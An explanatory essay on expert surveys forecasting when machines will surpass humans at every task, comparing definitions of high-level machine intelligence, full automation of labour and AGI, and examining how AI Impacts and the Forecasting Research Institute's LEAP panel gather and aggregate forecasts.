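# When machines will surpass humans at every task, and why better parts do not yet make a better robot

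## What "better than humans at every task" means

One of the oldest questions in artificial intelligence (AI) is when machines will surpass people at every task, and researchers have mostly tried to answer it by polling one another. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) knew of 19 such surveys, the earliest from 1972. Current forecasts range from the next few years to the next century. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about how fast the technology will advance, and some arises because the people who wrote the questions had different events in mind. A few meant only desk work, while others meant all work, including plumbing and surgery.

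Robots already have sensors and motors that beat human organs on many measurements, but a whole robot still does most physical work worse than a person. A forecast of when machines will think better than people is therefore not a forecast of when they will be able to do everything people do. How a forecast should be interpreted depends on whether the question covered physical work.

### The definitions side by side

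The most quoted dates come from AI Impacts, a research project that has polled authors at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Its questionnaires define two milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) arrives once "unaided machines" can do "every task" better than human workers and at a lower cost. *Full automation of labor* (FAOL) is the point when engineers could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the full wording. For both questions, respondents were asked to set aside anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as acceptance as a jury member, and to consider whether someone could build the machine, not whether anyone uses it.

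Neither definition mentions bodies, but on a plain reading "every task" includes physical work. AI Impacts' list of individual tasks included folding laundry, wiring a new house and a 5-kilometre race for two-legged robots.

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one long and complicated task, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but respondents expected it decades later. In the latest wave, the even-odds date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. In the preprint of the AI Impacts paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested that respondents may picture physical handling when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may answer the FAOL question as if it concerned adoption. They also noted that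 only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The essay *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, by a former employee of AI Impacts, suggests that people may also take a "task" to be something narrow and well specified, whereas a job includes vague responsibilities.

Nobody has settled why respondents put full automation of labor (FAOL) so late. The explanation that they expect physical work to be hard to automate fits poorly with another of the survey's results. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 for an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable, the most common answers were computer and mathematical jobs (91), followed by jobs in the sciences (77). People who put FAOL late because of physical work would more likely name manual jobs.

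An older definition of HLMI sets a lower bar. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Such a machine only has to equal people, whatever it costs, and it can fall short in a large minority of professions. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that "most" was unclear, since it could refer to most professions or to the professions most working people do. These can easily differ, because a few occupations employ very large numbers of people and many others employ hardly anyone. A machine could therefore master most of the job titles in a census but not the jobs most people do.

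Zhang and colleagues used another threshold in their 2019 survey: machines that can "collectively" perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each one. They set no condition on cost.

Definitions of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) often leave out physical work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), in which the Forecasting Research Institute reports forecasts from a standing panel, uses a definition that covers only mainly non-physical occupations. In each occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same article instead requires "top human performance", which is a stricter test. Looser definitions lead to earlier dates. In a poll of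 103 researchers by the outlet Cybernews, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Saying that HLMI already exists would imply that machines can also do physical jobs, such as wiring a house, more cheaply than a human worker.

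| Definition | How much work | Physical tasks | Cost condition | Feasibility or adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task | Included, though not spelled out | Cheaper than human workers | Feasibility |
| FAOL, Grace and colleagues | Every occupation | Included, though not spelled out | Cheaper than human workers | Feasibility |
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | Included where a profession needs them | None | The machine exists |
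| Human-level machine intelligence, Zhang and colleagues | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Included, though not spelled out | None | Machines are able to do the work |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Excluded | Up to five times human cost | The system is on sale |

### From feasible to in use

None of these definitions requires adoption, but they differ in how close to adoption the technology must be. For single tasks, AI Impacts called something feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it within a year if it chose to, so a task can qualify even if no machine does it yet. Müller and Bostrom asked when the machine would exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to be on the market, even if nobody has bought it.

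The only economic condition in HLMI and FAOL is that the machine works more cheaply than a person. This removes an employer's most obvious reason to wait before adopting it, but others remain, such as law, liability, customers' preferences and the trouble of reorganising a workplace. The definitions also don't specify how many machines to assume when calculating the cost. A single prototype robot costs far more than the ten-thousandth copy, so a respondent who pictures the prototype will give a later date than one who pictures the copy.

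How long adoption will lag behind feasibility is a separate dispute. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference keynote by a co-author of the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, because factors other than capability govern deployment. If that is right, most people could still be going to work as usual in the year HLMI arrives, and this would not make the forecast date wrong.

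### Why "every" is demanding

Machines surpass humans at every task only when they surpass them at the last one. If they surpass humans at nine tasks in 2030 and at the tenth in 2070, the date for all ten is 2070. Progress on the nine brings that date forward only if it also helps with the tenth.

The chance that machines can do every task can be much lower than the chance that they can do each one. Suppose each of ten tasks has a 90% chance of being within machines' reach by 2040. If the tasks are independent, so that success at one gives no information about the others, the chance of all ten by 2040 is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. For the joint chance to reach 90%, each task would need a chance of about 99%. With 39 independent tasks, the number on the AI Impacts list in 2023, the joint chance at 90% each is below 2%.

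Now suppose instead that all ten tasks depend on the same advance in learning methods, so that machines will do either all of them or none. The chance of all ten is then 90%. A case in between is probably more realistic. Suppose there is a 5% chance that progress stalls and machines do none of the tasks, and that otherwise the tasks are independent, each likely enough to keep its overall chance at 90%. The chance of all ten is then about 55%. It could even be zero if each task fails in a different tenth of the possible futures, because machines would then fail at one task in every future.

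So a forecaster needs a view on each task and on how closely progress on one task tracks progress on others. Some evidence suggests that progress is linked across text-based tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI output on over 6,000 such tasks. It found capabilities rising broadly and continuously, with little sign of abrupt jumps confined to narrow sets of tasks, as one would expect if a common cause improved performance on many tasks at once. However, the study covered only tasks that a language model can attempt, and its standard was work of minimally sufficient quality, which is well short of better than human. The cause of improvement in tasks such as writing reports may also do little for physical tasks such as laying cable.

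Researchers do not seem to apply the last-task rule when they answer surveys. In 2023 the aggregate forecast gave even odds of HLMI within 24 years, but even odds of machines solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. It therefore placed every task three years before one of those tasks. This does not show that any individual was inconsistent, because mostly different people answered the two questions, and it is also unclear whether such problems are within human ability at all. In a later survey, Zhang and colleagues replaced "every task" with "almost all", which should have brought the date forward, but they got 2060, while the 2016 survey, analysed by the same method, had given 2058. Respondents may well be dating a general idea of very capable machines and paying little attention to whether the question says "every"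 or "almost all".

It is also hard to know which task will be last. The mathematics problem had the latest date on the 2023 list, well after wiring a house, which was forecast at 17 years. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) records that an AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium Prize problems, was announced in September 2026. The announcement alone does not establish a verified proof, but if the solution holds up, AI completed the task researchers expected to be last about 24 years ahead of the forecast, and a different task will be last.

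The same thing happens on a smaller scale inside a single occupation. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI output, because earlier steps had sped up and the slower later steps now limited the pace of the work.

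### Components and functions

A *component* is one part of a machine or body, such as a camera, a motor, an eye or a muscle. A *function* is something the whole machine or body does, such as walking, lifting or folding a shirt. The definitions above are all about functions, but much of the evidence that robots have overtaken people is about components.

Suppose a robot has a camera that resolves finer detail than a human eye, and its owner asks it to find her keys. The robot has to decide which room to try, get there, point the camera at likely places, recognise a key from the half-inch that sticks out under a newspaper, and perhaps lift the newspaper. If it fails at any of these steps, it won't find the keys, however sharp its camera is. The owner sees less detail, but she remembers that she came in through the kitchen and can start looking there.

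Better components are therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary for better function. A dishwasher has no eyes or hands, yet it cleans plates by a method no person would use. It does not count as unaided, because somebody has to load it.

### Better than whom, and by what measure

"Human workers" in the HLMI definition could mean average workers, experts or the best in the world. Other definitions are more specific. Zhang and colleagues use the median person paid for the task, and the Forecasting Research Institute uses the 90th percentile. The choice can determine whether a machine counts as better than humans. For example, a robot that runs 5 kilometres in 20 minutes is faster than most adults but slower than any elite runner.

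Standards also vary within a single survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first AI Impacts survey, summarises its milestones as matching or surpassing expert or professional performance. AI Impacts' 2023 list uses a novice as the standard for some computer games, a professional game tester for others and a fluent amateur for one kind of translation. If the standard is the record holder at each task, the machine is compared with a team of specialists rather than any single worker an employer could hire, because no one person holds every record.

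Physical comparisons also need a common measure. A 2,000-kilogram machine that lifts 100 kilograms lifts more than a 75-kilogram person who lifts 50, but the machine lifts only a twentieth of its own weight, while the person lifts two thirds. Engineers often divide by mass or by power for this reason, and that is the fair comparison for a robot that must carry its own motors and battery through a doorway. For a crane bolted to a factory floor, the cost of the lift matters rather than these ratios.

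### Some hard cases

"Unaided" presumably means without human help, which rules out teleoperation, where a person controls the robot from a distance. A robot arm can still draw power from a cable, so one that packs boxes at a bench can qualify for that task. It cannot qualify for work on a roof or in a field beyond the cable's reach, and "every task" includes many such jobs.

A wheeled robot that cannot climb stairs is not by itself evidence against HLMI, because the definition uses the plural "machines" and another machine may be able to climb them. The robot's owner could also install a lift, but the comparison with a human worker should then include the lift's price, since the worker could use the stairs.

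A fleet of specialised machines can count as a match for one person under HLMI, and also under the definition by Zhang and colleagues, which includes the word "collectively". Müller and Bostrom, and the Forecasting Research Institute, refer to a single system, so on a strict reading a fleet does not qualify. Under HLMI, the fleet must also meet the cost condition. A hotel cleaner makes the bed, scrubs the bath, vacuums and notices that the lamp is broken. Four machines could share that work, but each would be idle for most of the shift, and together they would have to cost less than her wage.

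Some jobs depend partly on the worker being human. The AI Impacts wording excludes only those aspects of a job, so a machine would not need a priest's standing with the congregation, but it would still have to keep the accounts and get the roof repaired. It is unclear where the line falls for a nurse or a stage actor, and two respondents who draw it differently will give dates for different events. Müller and Bostrom's "most professions" and the 90% thresholds used elsewhere leave room for a few such jobs without respondents having to decide where the line falls.

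## Surveys of AI researchers

For several years, the usual forecast came from Müller and Bostrom, who polled experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by some date between 2040 and 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Surveys by AI Impacts, which asked many more people about a stricter standard, have since superseded that poll. AI Impacts has asked its question four times in nearly the same words, so the results also show how opinion has changed.

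### The four AI Impacts waves

The first two waves, in 2016 and the summer of 2022, went to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. Almost all the questions were the same in both waves, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The 2016 answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 and of FAOL by 2136. In 2022, 738 people replied, 17% of those AI Impacts contacted. Their answers put the HLMI date one year earlier, at 2060, and the FAOL date 28 years later, at 2164.

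In October 2023 AI Impacts expanded its survey to include authors from three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). It wrote to around 20,000 people and heard from 2,778, or 15%. Grace and colleagues reported that respondents' combined forecast was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the dates were 2037 and 2116. Few respondents saw every question, so 1,714 answered the one about HLMI and 774 the one about FAOL.

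AI Impacts ran the fourth wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The following figures come from Portfolio's press report on the paper. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in the same six venues in 2023. 2,052 people (10%) replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after the researchers removed those they had invited by mistake. Both even-odds dates, 2042 and 2098, were earlier than in any previous wave.

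| Wave | Venues | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 6 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 6 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Some reports, including Portfolio's, give 2059 as the 2022 survey's forecast for HLMI. AI Impacts first published that figure, then revised it to 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning.

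Respondents put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024, a drop of 27 years. Eight of those years passed between the two forecasts. The other 19 came from respondents changing their minds, and nearly all of that change came after the summer of 2022.

### From three answers to one date

For each milestone, respondents give three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two formats. In the *fixed-probabilities* format, AI Impacts asks how many years it will take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the *fixed-years* format, it asks how likely the milestone is within 10, 20 and 40 years, or within 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL. Each person keeps one format for the whole survey.

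AI Impacts then fits a curve from the gamma family to each person's three points, which gives that person a probability for every future year. Each curve starts at zero today and rises smoothly towards 100%. Two numbers define it, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches over time. The fitting program finds the two numbers that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the person's own probabilities.

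The next step is to average the curves, one year at a time. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that HLMI arrives within t years, F₂(t) the second's, and so on for n people, the aggregate is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

Ada, Ben and Cleo are three invented respondents. Ada thinks HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 23. For the same probabilities, Ben answers 10, 30 and 70 years, and Cleo answers 32, 100 and 232. Each set of answers happens to lie almost exactly on a gamma curve, and the three curves give the following probabilities.

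| Years from now | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 11% | 1% | 21% |
| 20 | 85% | 31% | 5% | 40% |
| 28 | 95% | 46% | 8% | 50% |
| 30 | 96% | 50% | 9% | 52% |
| 100 | 100% | 98% | 50% | 83% |

The average forecast reaches 50% after about 28 years, so a newspaper would report that experts expect HLMI in 28 years. Only Ben's forecast is close to that. Ada gives HLMI a 95% chance of arriving by then, and Cleo gives it 8%.

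If Cleo multiplied all her dates by ten, her even-odds date would be 1,000 years away, and the aggregate would move from 28 years to about 32. If AI Impacts had averaged the three even-odds dates instead, the result would have jumped from 47 years to 347. Real respondents do give answers like Cleo's, and even more extreme ones. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

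Averaging probabilities therefore keeps a few enormous numbers from dominating the result, but it also discards information. If one person gives an event a 10% chance, the average is 5.05% when a second person answers 0.1% and 5.5% when the second person answers 1%, so a tenfold difference in the second answer barely changes the result. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead would give about 1.0% and 3.2%. Adamczewski could not use this method because many people had answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer determines the whole average.

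He preferred the median curve, which in the example is Ben's and crosses 50% at 30 years, but he had very little confidence that this was an improvement. Using the median changes the later part of the forecast a good deal, especially for FAOL. The average FAOL curve for 2023 does not reach 80% until 2843, because a sizeable group of respondents thought full automation very unlikely even after centuries. The median does not depend on how far out that group is.

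The gamma curve also has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot always pass through all three points, and minimizing squared error sometimes fits one of them badly. One respondent put the chance at 90% after 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. The squared error reflects a miss of only ten percentage points, but the miss turns odds of 9 to 1 into several thousand to 1. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. The aggregate hardly changed when Adamczewski substituted curves that pass through all three points, so the fault matters more for studying individual answers than for the headline result.

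Extrapolation is a more serious concern for FAOL. Respondents given the fixed-years format estimated its probability for dates up to 50 years ahead, and their average for the last date, 2073, was 25%. The even-odds year of 2116 is more than four decades later, so for this half of the sample it depends heavily on how the fitted curves continue. HLMI doesn't have this problem because the average answer was already 55% for the last date asked about, 40 years ahead.

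### Asking for a year or for a probability

In the 2023 survey, researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depended on how the question was asked. Those asked how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability put a 50% chance at 17 years, while those asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years put it at 34. Both formats can express the same belief, and AI Impacts assigned them at random, so the difference comes from the question rather than the respondents. AI Impacts' published forecast of 24 years gives the two formats equal weight.

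The wording of the question also affects forecasts for single occupations. When respondents were asked how likely it was that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When others were asked in which year the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, and they found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022. The listed years may work as a hint. A person who sees "10, 20 and 40 years" may take 40 years to be a long time and spread the probabilities across the range. It is also easy to type 0% when a question allows it, whereas a person who must name the year when the chance reaches 10% has to imagine the milestone happening.

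Question format affects comparisons with older polls. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to name years and reported the medians. In AI Impacts' 2023 data, the median answers of the people who named years were 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI and 50 years for a 90% chance, or 2043 and 2073. Müller and Bostrom obtained nearly the same dates a decade earlier. The 2023 respondents were dating a harder milestone, so the similar dates imply that they expected faster progress. Much of the apparent change between well-known surveys can come from the question format and the way answers are combined.

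### The distance between HLMI and FAOL

Full automation of labor (FAOL) should come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), yet respondents in 2023 predicted it would come 69 years later. The published data allow some tests of the possible explanations.

Different people answered the two questions, but they were assigned at random, so it is implausible that the FAOL group was simply more sceptical. With 1,714 people in one group and 774 in the other, chance could produce a small difference in outlook, but it could hardly produce a gap of 69 years, or one in the same direction in all four waves.

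The method of aggregation cannot be the main cause either, because the gap already appears in the raw answers. Among people who named years, the median time until a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among people who named probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. The FAOL question also had a longer list of years, running to 50 instead of 40, but this does not explain the gap, because people who named years never saw a list and still gave later answers for FAOL.

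The instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption applied only to HLMI, but this difference alone does not explain the early forecasts well. By Adamczewski's reading, the average HLMI curve reaches 80% in 2110. FAOL reaches only 50% at about that time, so if the instruction explained the whole gap, respondents would have to see a nearly 40% chance that some disruption blocks automation (0.62 × 0.8 is roughly 0.5). That is pessimistic but possible. Even if the disruption struck immediately, however, FAOL would reach 10% when HLMI reached about 16%, which is around 2030, whereas the survey's date for a 10% chance of FAOL was 2037. A disruption later in the century would affect the early dates even less.

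Physical work is the explanation most relevant to robots, but computing and scientific jobs top the list of occupations expected to be automated last, which counts against it. Grace and colleagues report health care (56 answers), management (49) and the arts and media (39) as the next categories. Surgeons, nurses and many laboratory scientists work with their hands, so physical work may still play some part.

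A more promising explanation is the set of questions that preceded FAOL. Respondents first estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and estimate a year for that too. They therefore reached FAOL with a year in mind for a difficult case, and could not give an earlier year for all occupations without contradicting themselves. The HLMI question had no such preparation, so respondents asked about "every task" could answer from a general impression of where AI is heading.

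If this is right, the FAOL answers are in one respect more careful, because those respondents had looked for the hardest case. But it doesn't explain why FAOL was forecast to be 93 years away when the latest date on the separate list of 39 tasks was only 27 years away. Either the list omits whatever makes jobs hard to automate, or a job seems harder to automate than the tasks it contains. AI Impacts could test the effect of the preparation by asking a random half of the HLMI group about the same series of occupations first.

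No published result distinguishes these explanations from the possibility that some respondents estimated when the technology would be adopted instead of when it would be feasible. Several of these causes may contribute.

Adamczewski treats the two questions as alternative wordings of one and pools the answers with equal weight. With his median method, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. His reason is partly practical, because readers had in effect chosen the earlier answer, HLMI, without having any argument for it. He looked at 20 academic articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

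Pooling prevents that choice, but 2073 is an awkward figure too, because it falls between two groups who answered very differently and would change if one question were judged better than the other. For the question of when machines will do *all* work, including physical work, it seems safer to consider both 2042 and 2098, since the definitions give no reason to prefer 2042 as a reading of the latest survey.

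### Who replied

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part in its survey, so even a modest difference of opinion between them and the respondents would affect the results. If respondents on average gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and non-respondents would have said 40%, the average for everyone contacted would be 41.5%, and the chance would reach 50% perhaps a decade later.

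AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics from October 2025, argues that large-scale bias is unlikely. The response rate was ordinary for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but also that lists of over 20,000 people tend to produce about 10%. AI Impacts paid respondents $50 and sent several reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so strong views about the dangers of AI gave people little reason to take part or decline. About 95% of those who answered one question in 2023 reached the end, compared with 73% in 2022.

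AI Impacts also looked up demographic details of people who had not replied. Women took part at about two thirds of the overall rate, but they were only around a tenth of the population, so their lower response rate had a limited effect on the results. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast date slightly earlier.

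Most of this defence concerns the survey's questions about human extinction, which have attracted more criticism than the dates it forecasts. One of its best arguments is that respondents who had thought little about the social effects of advanced AI gave the same median risk as the whole sample. This counters the charge that worried people inflated the risk figures, but it doesn't show whether researchers excited about fast progress were more willing to take a 15-minute survey about it.

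The 2024 wave is somewhat weaker on these points. Its response rate was 10%, and AI Impacts excluded 23% of replies. The *FAQ* had criticised a rival survey for a 4% response rate and for excluding 20% of completed questionnaires. Excluding people who should never have received an invitation is reasonable, but it suggests that the contact list had become less accurate.

The sample probably also includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. This may make the forecast date later. Portfolio cites a separate expert panel whose median member expects far less progress than the heads of the leading companies do, although a company's researchers may not share its chief executive's views.

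### Whether AI authors can know

The people in the sample publish on machine learning, and none of the six venues is devoted to robotics, yet HLMI includes physical work such as wiring houses and nursing patients. An author who trains language models may know a good deal about how quickly learning methods improve but very little about gearboxes, batteries or the price of a mechanical hand. A survey of roboticists might give an earlier or later date, and we cannot infer which from the AI Impacts average.

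Grace and colleagues concede that the respondents are not trained forecasters, and they cite evidence that subject experts often forecast poorly. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when machines will be smarter than people, so most of the dates came from people who had not. AI Impacts takes the low figure as reassurance that campaigners did not dominate the sample.

The main argument on the other side is that the average of many poor guesses can be a good one. This works when the errors are unrelated, because guesses that are too early and too late cancel out, but it fails when everybody errs in the same direction. The question format causes this kind of shared error. Asking for probabilities instead of years doubled the predicted wait for HLMI, so at least one of the two averages must be badly off, however many people contributed to it.

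AI Impacts also argues that policy always depends on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are better than the decision-maker's unstated ones. That is a fair reason to run the survey, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, and AI Impacts says the numbers should be treated as rough estimates.

The survey offers one other way to estimate a date, which relies less on intuition about the far future. AI Impacts asked researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If someone has worked in an area for five years and thinks it has covered a fifth of the distance, the area has 20 years to go at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, which is much closer to the HLMI date than to the FAOL date. However, the question covers only individual areas of AI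 research, so it leaves out any kind of work that none of them is trying to automate.

### Thirteen years in fourteen months

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. The four venues added in 2023 are unlikely to explain the shift, because the 58% of that year's respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample. Chance is also an unlikely cause. Grace and colleagues compared the answers of respondents who named years, using a test that discounts extreme values. Differences as large as those they found would arise by chance about once in 10,000 times for HLMI and once in 200 for FAOL.

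So researchers did change their minds, but it is less clear what about. Both waves included 32 identical questions about single tasks, and the forecast dates for these moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. If ChatGPT had convinced researchers that machines would soon master particular skills, one would expect a larger shift in these dates. The mismatch is greater in the comparison with 2016. By 2023 the forecast date for HLMI was 14 years earlier than in the original survey, but the dates for 15 of that survey's 18 tasks were later.

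The data fit two explanations for why the HLMI date moved more than the dates for individual tasks. The difference may be reasonable, because most tasks on the list were already forecast to be less than ten years away and had little room to move, while the HLMI date depends on hard problems that the list may not contain. The general success of language models could have persuaded researchers that the same methods would solve those problems. Alternatively, answers about "every task" may reflect researchers' general optimism, which rose between surveys.

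The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in one wave and five years earlier in the next. Two shifts in the same direction suggest that respondents had been underestimating progress, at least as they themselves later saw it, since someone who expects next year's evidence to bring a date forward should bring it forward today. For the same reason, it would be rash to assume that the date will keep moving earlier. If the next shift were easy to predict, well-informed respondents would already have made it.

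### Reading an even-odds year

The years 2047 and 2042 are when an average forecast curve reaches a 50% chance of HLMI, though reports often say that researchers "expect" HLMI in those years. The curve is very flat. In 2023 it gave HLMI a 20% chance by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110. It is almost impossible to refute an even-odds year with a single event, so the forecast would be consistent with HLMI arriving in 2030 and also with 2031 passing without it.

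The published graphs can make the forecast look firmer than it is. The band around the curve shows only how precisely the average opinion was measured, and it is narrow because the survey had thousands of respondents. Individual answers varied widely. In Adamczewski's pooled data, a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. For FAOL alone, the answers for 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%, so an average of 50% would reflect disagreement between two groups rather than shared uncertainty.

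Researchers seem unaware of how much they disagree about the timing of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). When AI Impacts asked them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about this, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

The series is much better evidence that forecasts have changed than it is for the dates themselves. AI Impacts put the same question to similar people and processed the answers in the same way, so the faults of the method affect every wave, and the move from 2060 to 2042 is hard to dismiss as an artefact. The dates also don't separate progress in thinking from progress in physical work. A respondent who expects superb software by 2030 and clumsy robots until 2060 gives the same answer as one who expects both problems to be solved in 2060.

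Even the latest wave was more than 18 months old when it appeared. The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, from October 2026, is newer, though it covered only intellectual tasks. According to Playtech, 24.3% expected AGI within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Together with the 22.3% who thought AGI already existed, they make up about two thirds of respondents. But 52.4% thought reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. With so few respondents, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, even if the sample was fair.

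## Forecasts that can be checked

AI Impacts never named a judge to decide whether high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had arrived, so people could still be arguing about its forecasts after the event. Some forecasters avoid this by attaching a test to each question and stating who will rule on it. But a test clear enough to settle an argument usually covers less than people wanted to know, and it often leaves out physical work.

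### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project, as a running record of forecasts by AI experts, superforecasters and the public. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has more than 330 experts, including computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. It also has 60 superforecasters, who earned the title by predicting very accurately in earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics.

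Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work. The institute reported that the median expert gave a probability of 80%. The experts' median year, if this happens, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, and their median year was 2047.

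The 2050 date applies only to futures in which the panel agrees before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance of that happening gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. That year is approximate because the median probability and the median year may not come from the same person, but it is a fairer figure than 2050 to compare with an ordinary even-odds date.

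In the latest AI Impacts survey that date was 2042 for HLMI, which includes physical work. The researchers in that survey therefore expected the broader milestone some 15 years earlier than LEAP's experts expected a narrower one, even though LEAP's experts answered later and had seen more recent progress. The gap could arise partly because LEAP's experts include economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists, because the two projects combine answers differently, and because LEAP counts its milestone as reached only when its panel recognises it.

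The quartiles probably also understate how unsettled expert opinion is. The years 2039 and 2065 seem to describe a typical expert's uncertainty, which would leave out disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts across all its questions to such disagreement, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

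The institute asked the panel about robotics in a separate wave, so the AGI dates should not be taken as the panel's view of when robots will do physical work.

### When the panel is the judge

On some questions, LEAP's panelists both make the forecasts and judge the outcomes. In the first wave, in 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. It then asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

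The share of panelists expected to call progress rapid is not the same as the probability that progress will be rapid. Suppose Ann is certain that progress will be middling and that 23% of panelists, who are easily impressed, will call it rapid. Bob thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist will call it rapid, and that otherwise none will. Both give an expected share of 23%, but Ann gives rapid progress no chance.

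Bob's answer also depends on how the institute scores him. It uses squared error, so if he answers x, with shares written as fractions, his expected penalty is

0.23(1 − x)² + 0.77x²,

which is smallest when x is 0.23. If the institute used the plain size of the error instead, his best answer would be zero, since he thinks zero is the likelier result. It is doubtful that many respondents worked this out at the end of a question more than three pages long. Some probably just gave their own probability of rapid progress.

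After critics raised the problem, the institute corrected the report and its launch post. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This matches the question, though nobody can know how many people answered it as written. Researchers on the project defended the indirect wording by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, whereas researchers can count the panel's votes and reward accurate forecasts. That is a reasonable defence of asking the question, but the answer still isn't the probability of the rapid scenario.

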